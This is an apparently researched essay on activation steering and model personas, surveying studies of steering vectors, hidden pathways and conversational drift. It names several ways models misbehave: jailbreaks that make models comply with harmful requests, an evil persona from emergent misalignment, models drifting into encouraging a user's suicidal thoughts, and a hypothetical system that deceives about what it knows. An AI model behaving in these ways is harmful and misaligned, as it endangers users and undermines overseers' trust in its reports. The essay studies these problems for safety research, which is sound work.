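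Suppose a state consists of two numbers and later layers read only the first. The states (5.5, 4) and (5.5, 40) then have the same effect, even if no text would ever produce (5.5, 40). But if a normally inactive component responds whenever the second number exceeds 10, (5.5, 40) will activate it. That component could then produce the expected answer through a computation the network doesn't otherwise use.

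Nobody has run this test on a steered character. Models drift along the Assistant Axis in ordinary conversations, which is some evidence that steering along it finds characters they already have. This evidence is weaker for steering strong enough that the model starts to use the same mystical voice for every role.

### Vectors trained to produce a behavior

Researchers can also train a steering vector directly, adjusting it until the model produces the desired text while leaving the network's weights unchanged. Two experiments from 2026 tested how much such vectors can do.

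*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a forum post, describes vectors that made Qwen3-4B-Base act as an assistant. The author trained either one or three vectors for each of the model's 36 layers, on between 100 and 20,000 example conversations. The vectors contained at most 276,000 trained numbers in total, compared with about 4 billion in the network. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the steered model on 25 conversational tasks.

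The best versions came close to the official chat model. They followed instructions and consistently called themselves AI assistants. Their main weakness was that they sometimes didn't end their reply and went on to write the user's next message. One of the better versions typically lasted six to eight exchanges before this happened.

The author concludes that the base model already had what it needed to be an assistant and that the vectors selected it. The training supports this, because even the version trained on 100 conversations could act as an assistant, and 100 conversations can't teach a network French history. The vectors were also short. In most versions they started at a length of about 0.5 and shrank in later layers, while the activations in most layers were 400 to 1,000 long. Each vector therefore disturbed the network far less than ordinary steering does, although dozens of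 them acted together.

The assistant is an easy character to steer toward, however, because recent pre-training text contains many conversations with chatbots. At about three times their trained strength, the vectors also tended to make the model answer in Spanish, which was unrelated to their purpose.

A second experimenter then used the same approach on a much stranger task, training vectors to make Qwen3-8B act as an activation oracle, a system that describes activations in words. The experimenter inserted activations recorded from another text at a placeholder in the prompt, then asked the model a question about them. On a test of identifying a secret word, the vectors, with about 295,000 trained numbers, did nearly as well as a standard oracle with 600 times as many. They did clearly worse than the standard oracle at recovering facts about invented people. Without the trained vectors,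 accuracy fell to chance.

No character in the pre-training text receives a list of activations and reports what it contains. A trained vector can therefore produce behavior that doesn't belong to any existing character, so its success doesn't by itself show that it found one. The vectors probably didn't create the ability from nothing, though. The network's later layers already read activations, and the vectors may have put that ability to a new use.

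Training the oracle vectors used about a million examples, while 100 to 20,000 conversations were enough for the assistant. Singling out a character the network already represents should take far fewer examples than learning a new skill. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differ and the oracle might have worked with less data.

An earlier paper, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, supports the same conclusion. A vector trained on one arithmetic prompt, with no target answer, made Qwen-1.8B-Base reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. One prompt can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability.

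If a steering vector affects answers on subjects its training never covered, it probably corresponds to a concept the network already uses. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studied cases where fine-tuning on a narrow set of facts changed a model's behavior much more widely. In many of them, the fine-tuning had in effect added one constant steering vector toward a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch also produced the same broad change.

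### Averages and optimized vectors

A vector averaged from a model's activations during role-play is better evidence of an existing character than a vector trained to produce one. To compute the economist's vector, Lu and colleagues had the model play an economist and recorded its activations. The network reached those states by processing text, without steering. Training, however, can find any direction that produces the right output, whether or not the network normally uses it.

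*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that this difference can matter. The researchers planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate and change the answer when an intervention put the network in an unusual state. Because the researchers had planted the pathways, they could switch them off and see which interventions depended on them. The tasks were simple word choices, such as "is" or "are" and "he" or "she".

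On the pronoun task, the researchers trained directions to change the model's answer while the planted pathways were present. For the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the successes came mainly through the planted pathway. These cases couldn't be identified by their distance from natural activations, and on this task the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others. This is another reason not to judge a steered character by whether its activations exactly match those from a prompt.

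The problem was much rarer in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on detectably unusual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting, a grammar task where the researchers kept the training from using the directions that normally carry the answer. Optimization evidently uses a hidden pathway if there is one, but ordinary networks may have few that matter. Liu and Chen can't rule out that there are more, because their method often misses pathways whose individual parts all stay within their normal range. The tests also involved tasks like choosing a pronoun, which is very different from playing a character.

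Marks and colleagues describe a similar problem with prompts. Researchers have optimized strings of text into gibberish that makes chat models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think the gibberish exploits a bug that makes the network simulate the assistant badly, and doubt that the model represents the assistant as someone gibberish would persuade. They compare the effect to changing a character's behavior by getting the story's author drunk. An optimized steering vector could exploit a similar bug.

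Averages also have a drawback, because researchers can compute an economist's vector this way only if the model can already play an economist when asked. The prompt has therefore shown that the character is available before any steering. Steering then adds evidence that the direction causes the behavior and isn't just a by-product of it. Steering is more informative when the vector comes from one stage of training and works at another, as in the experiments on Gemma, Llama and OLMo.

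Steering strength also matters. Pushing the activations several times further than role-play ever moved them loses much of the advantage of using an average. SAE features are an intermediate case because an SAE learns them from natural activations, with no target output, but researchers often clamp them far above their natural values.

### Representations that are easy to find

Marks and colleagues warn that their own evidence may be biased, because representations that a network keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it learns in post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find the ones it kept, even if it had many others. For example, an SAE trained only on a base model cannot learn features that first appear in post-training. Lists of roles have a similar bias, since they include only characters that someone thought to name.

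*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) looked for new features more directly. It compared a base model with two versions of it, one trained on example answers and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The comparison used a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns from several models at once and shows how strongly each feature belongs to each model. In both Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, training on example answers introduced many features that were strongly specific to the new model. Reinforcement learning introduced far fewer and mostly changed the strength of shared features.

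So post-training can add representations as well as select among existing ones, and the balance depends on the method. This doesn't contradict the persona selection model if the new features are for things like formatting or solving particular problems. But if the new features shape the assistant's personality, then post-training partly created that personality, and a vector taken from the base model would miss what was added.

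The answer could also change with more post-training. Marks and colleagues expect it to make chat models less similar to their base models. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but by the end of that year they hadn't found the persona selection model any less useful. The steering comparisons between base and chat models cover only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how well they apply to the largest commercial models of late 2026.

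## What steerability shows about the range of characters

If steering can make Qwen speak as an economist from São Paulo, it's tempting to conclude that chat models still hold a large cast of characters behind the assistant. The argument has four steps:

1. Steering makes a model speak as a character other than the assistant.
2. The network already represented that character before anyone steered it.
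3. The characters that researchers have tried are a fair sample of those the network might represent.
4. Therefore the network still represents a wide range of characters.

Steering produces other speakers in open models of up to 70 billion parameters, at least when a prompt names the role. There is good evidence that the networks already represented traits and the general difference between the assistant and other roles, but weaker evidence that they already represented whole people. The most doubtful parts of the argument are whether the sample is fair and what counts as a wide range.

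### Who was in the sample

The largest sample of characters is Lu and colleagues' list of 275 roles. It leaves out characters that nobody thought to name and any role that the model couldn't play.

The steering test was even narrower, with only 50 roles close to the assistant. That made sense for measuring the loss of the assistant's identity, but 50 mostly professional roles are a poor sample of a range of characters that includes ghosts and demons.

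The models had already played these characters when prompted, so steering didn't reveal any new ones either. The evidence for a wide range therefore comes almost entirely from prompting.

The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o is closer to a discovery, because OpenAI's researchers found it without specifying a villainous character in advance. But jailbreak prompts also activate the feature, so steering isn't the only way to elicit the persona.

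The choice of characters also affects which differences look important. Among Lu and colleagues' roles, the main difference was how much each resembled the assistant. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a different set of personas in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its first direction separated a persona that refuses from one that is frustrated, its second separated Chinese and Indian cultural personas, and its third separated writing with emoji from writing in capitals. The two studies also used different models, but a list that includes emoji users is more likely to produce an emoji direction than one that doesn't.

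### Few dimensions and many characters

Lu and colleagues also measured how many independent ways their roles differed. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the role vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of what is left, and so on. Although the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, a few components explained 70% of the variation among roles. They repeated the analysis with about 240 traits:

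| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of role variation | Components for 70% of trait variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

A small number of dimensions is compatible with a very large number of characters, so Gemma's four components do not mean that it has only four characters. If a network could distinguish only three positions on each component (low, middle and high), k components would allow 3ᵏ combinations, which is 81 for Gemma, 6,561 for Qwen and more than a billion for Llama. The choice of three positions is arbitrary, and many combinations may not correspond to any character the network can play.

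The result shows that the roles share a lot of structure. The first component ranks the roles in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant is almost at one end of this component but far from both ends of the next nine. The models agree less on later components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as a swarm or a hive to individuals such as a teenager, while in Gemma it runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

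The remaining 30% of the variation may contain what makes many characters distinct. A direction that distinguishes one role from several hundred others adds little to the total variation, so the analysis ranks it low even if it is what makes that role recognizable. Averaging removes more detail, since it would combine an economist from São Paulo and one from Oslo into the same role vector.

Lu and colleagues also checked how much these components matter when nobody asks for a role. In 18,777 assistant responses from a public collection of chats, the components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the responses. Not all of the explained variation is necessarily about character, because the same directions can also vary with the subject, as when the same speaker uses a different tone to discuss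 code and grief.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) found similar overlap in a smaller set that included three reasoning models, a type that Lu and colleagues didn't test. The study computed eight persona vectors per model and measured their effective rank, which would be 8 if all the directions mattered equally and close to 1 if a single direction dominated. The values ranged from 1.85 to 3.74. Eight personas are too few to show much about the total range, but the results suggest that steering toward two different personas often pushes a model partly in the same direction.

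### Shallow roles and stable personas

A model that can play a wide range of roles might still draw on only a few underlying characters. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish roles from personas, by which they mean stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that recur across contexts. On their account, a model can role-play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. They cite work in which convincing historical role-play left the model's internal representation of what is true largely unchanged, while emergent misalignment changed it more broadly.

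According to another study they cite, an assistant role-playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models tend to settle into a few stable regions of activation space, each corresponding to a persona. They see partial evidence for three: the assistant, the evil persona of emergent misalignment, and "Aura", a supposedly conscious being that some users believe they have met in a chatbot. For example, models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on extreme sports advice shifted in very similar directions, as they would if both were moving toward the same region.

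A network may contain more than these three personas. Researchers found these because they were studying assistants, harmful training and claims of consciousness, and nobody has searched systematically for others. Beckmann and Butlin also call the evidence for an organized space of personas promising but limited, since most of it comes from Lu and colleagues' study.

This distinction makes the São Paulo economist weaker evidence of range. Steering changed the speaker's biography, but may have left the assistant's beliefs and preferences in place. Researchers could check this in the model's activations. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, it responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, while in the evil persona it responds strongly to phishing. If steering toward a con artist changed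 the direction's responses in the same way, it would have changed the character's preferences as well as its biography.

### Why failure shows less than success

Steering a model into a consistent character shows that the model can produce that character, whatever the explanation. A failure to steer is harder to interpret, because a network can represent a character and still not respond to a particular steering vector.

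| Possible reason for failure | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor vector | The standard method gave no usable "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b | A vector from elsewhere works, as one from a fine-tuned variant did |
| Active resistance | Llama 3.3 70B sometimes breaks off a steered reply and returns to the question | The steered content appears first and then disappears |
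| Different encoding | Llama 3.1 8B was a poor Marie Curie when steered with one vector | A written instruction produces the character easily |
| Real absence | A private person who never appeared in the training text | Instructions, examples and all kinds of vector fail |

The absence of a character is the hardest of these to establish, because another method might work where earlier ones failed. Whether a character is absent also depends partly on how specifically it is described. A network that was not trained on any text about a particular village librarian can't represent that person, but it can probably play a village librarian and invent the details.

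A calculation with invented numbers shows how unequal the evidence is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network represents some character. If it does, steering works half the time, and if it doesn't, steering still produces something convincing 5% of the time. Then

P(represented | success) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 91%

P(represented | failure) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

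Successful steering adds 41 points to the probability that the network represents the character, while failure subtracts only 16. If a better method worked on 90% of the characters the network represents, failure would lower the probability to about 10%. As steering methods improve, failure should therefore be stronger evidence that the network doesn't represent a character, provided researchers have shown that the method works on similar characters in the same model.

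### Judging a model by its assistant

Developers mostly test a model by talking to its assistant persona. If the same network can also produce a con artist or a villain, good behavior from the assistant doesn't show how the network will behave as another character. This is a practical problem because persona-based jailbreaks have succeeded.

The assistant may not be a single well-defined character either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that developers never fully specified the assistant's character, so models fill the gaps with patterns from pre-training text and from inconsistent examples of assistant behavior. If so, test results from one setting may not describe the assistant in another.

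One can reply that a character reached only by changing activations may never appear in ordinary use. Users of Claude or GPT models can't add vectors to the residual stream, and strong steering can put a network into states unlike any that text produces. On this view, a steered villain has little relevance to a model's safety in ordinary use.

This reply is much weaker for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can steer them. It also doesn't cover characters that can be reached without steering. Researchers can use steering to help find a dangerous character, then check whether prompts, long conversations or further training bring out the same behavior.

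### Drift in ordinary conversation

A model can move away from its default persona without steering or a jailbreak, as happened in some of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering an AI's hidden sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen 3 32B told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In another, Llama 3.3 70B gradually presented itself as a companion to a distressed user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

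When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with activation capping, the models responded more cautiously and encouraged contact with other people. This suggests that the models' position on the Assistant Axis contributed to the harmful replies. The cases are more worrying than a model steered toward a villain because the users hadn't asked for another character. But researchers or other AI models wrote the users' messages, and the cases don't show how often models drift this way in conversations with real people.

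Beckmann and Butlin added a small experiment on how a drifted character persists. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They then moved the stored activations from the model's earlier replies about 15% along the Assistant Axis and left the text unchanged. They asked each version ten times who it was. The original called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited version called itself a language model every time. The model's answers evidently depended on its earlier activations as well as the words in the conversation.

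The best evidence from real use comes from *ContextEcho*, for which Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with coding agents. They copied a session at several points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

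After text from one long session, scores fell by at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might name Python instead. Results on simple factual questions barely changed, so the models hadn't just become worse at answering. In September 2026, the researchers added three newer models. Scores fell by 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

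This is a modest kind of drift. The models still identified themselves correctly, and a model can have a favorite programming language and remain an assistant. The change also appeared early and didn't grow over the session. Its size depended heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, but the consensus of five judges was only 0.037. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most than on how much they drifted.

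Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift in Qwen 3 32B by steering it toward the assistant. Steering restored the model's position on the Assistant Axis, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 instead of recovering. They tested only one layer and a few strengths, and didn't check separately whether the text stayed fluent. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's position on the axis as a measure of which character is speaking. The axis may track large changes, such as a model claiming to be a ghost, better than small changes in tone.

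Models can drift from the assistant character during real conversations, so studying that character alone doesn't fully show how they behave in use. Still, not every character that steering can produce is equally relevant. Researchers could measure how far a model's activations move in real conversations and then steer only within that range. A harmful character that appeared within it would be a more realistic concern than one that appeared only far outside it.

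### Whether anything besides characters drives behavior

Even a complete list of a network's characters might not explain everything it does. Marks and colleagues describe several views of what else could shape its behavior. In what they call the operating system view, which resembles the older idea of a language model as a simulator, only the characters have goals. At the other extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the network itself is a hidden agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes. In the router view, which falls between these two, a simple learned mechanism chooses which character to play.

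| View | Where goals come from | What steering toward an economist would do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The characters | Change which character the network simulates |
| Router | The characters and the mechanism that selects them | Override or influence the selection |
| Hidden agent | The network itself | Change the character that the agent plays |

The assistant might instead be a role played by another humanlike character, as an actor plays Hamlet. Or the network might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, although the assistant does not plan to.

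We can't use steering toward characters to choose among these views, because all of them are consistent with both its success and its failure. If a steered model returned to being the assistant, a simulator might have assigned the assistant a higher probability based on the text, a router might have switched back, or a hidden agent might have resumed its usual role.

Marks and colleagues give an example of behavior that could come from a router. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob for that one subject. In the second case the system is deceptive although neither character is. An honesty vector might make the lying Alice tell the truth, but it wouldn't change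 Bob's answer, because he is already honest. An experimenter who didn't know about the switch could wrongly conclude that the vector was poor or that the model resisted steering.

The text that chat models write outside a chat offers some evidence about whether a hidden agent with its own goals is running the network. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's message, it didn't write a poem. It treated the sentence as part of a data file for a programming notebook and continued the file, much as a base model would. If there were a hidden agent, one might expect some sign of its goals in this kind of text, and Marks and colleagues usually see none. They count this against strong versions of the hidden-agent view, though an agent with no reason to act in that setting would produce the same text.

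Their coin-flip test suggests the opposite. They wrote a user's message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be asked to answer a probability question about dice if a coin landed heads, or to write a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across many pairs of tasks, while the base model gave the preferred outcome a probability of about 50%.

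The assistant's preferences affected the text even though the model was completing the user's words, so post-training must have changed more than how the assistant speaks. A hidden agent that shares those preferences would explain this. So would a network that has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant would prefer, or one in which the assistant's traits have spread to every character. Marks and colleagues conclude that their observations don't show which explanation is right.

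It's also unclear whether any of the characters is an agent in its own right. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged*, a forum post, discusses this question, which comes from Long, Sebo and colleagues. They also ask whether the assistant has a special status among the characters, and combining the coin-flip test with steering could help answer that. Researchers could steer a model toward a villain character while it writes its own replies, switch the steering off, and then have it complete a user's coin flip. If the result now favored the harmful task, the preferences would seem to belong to whichever character had been speaking. If it still favored the dice question, the assistant's preferences would seem to be built more deeply into the network. Either result could be consistent with a hidden agent, so the test wouldn't settle whether the characters themselves are agents.
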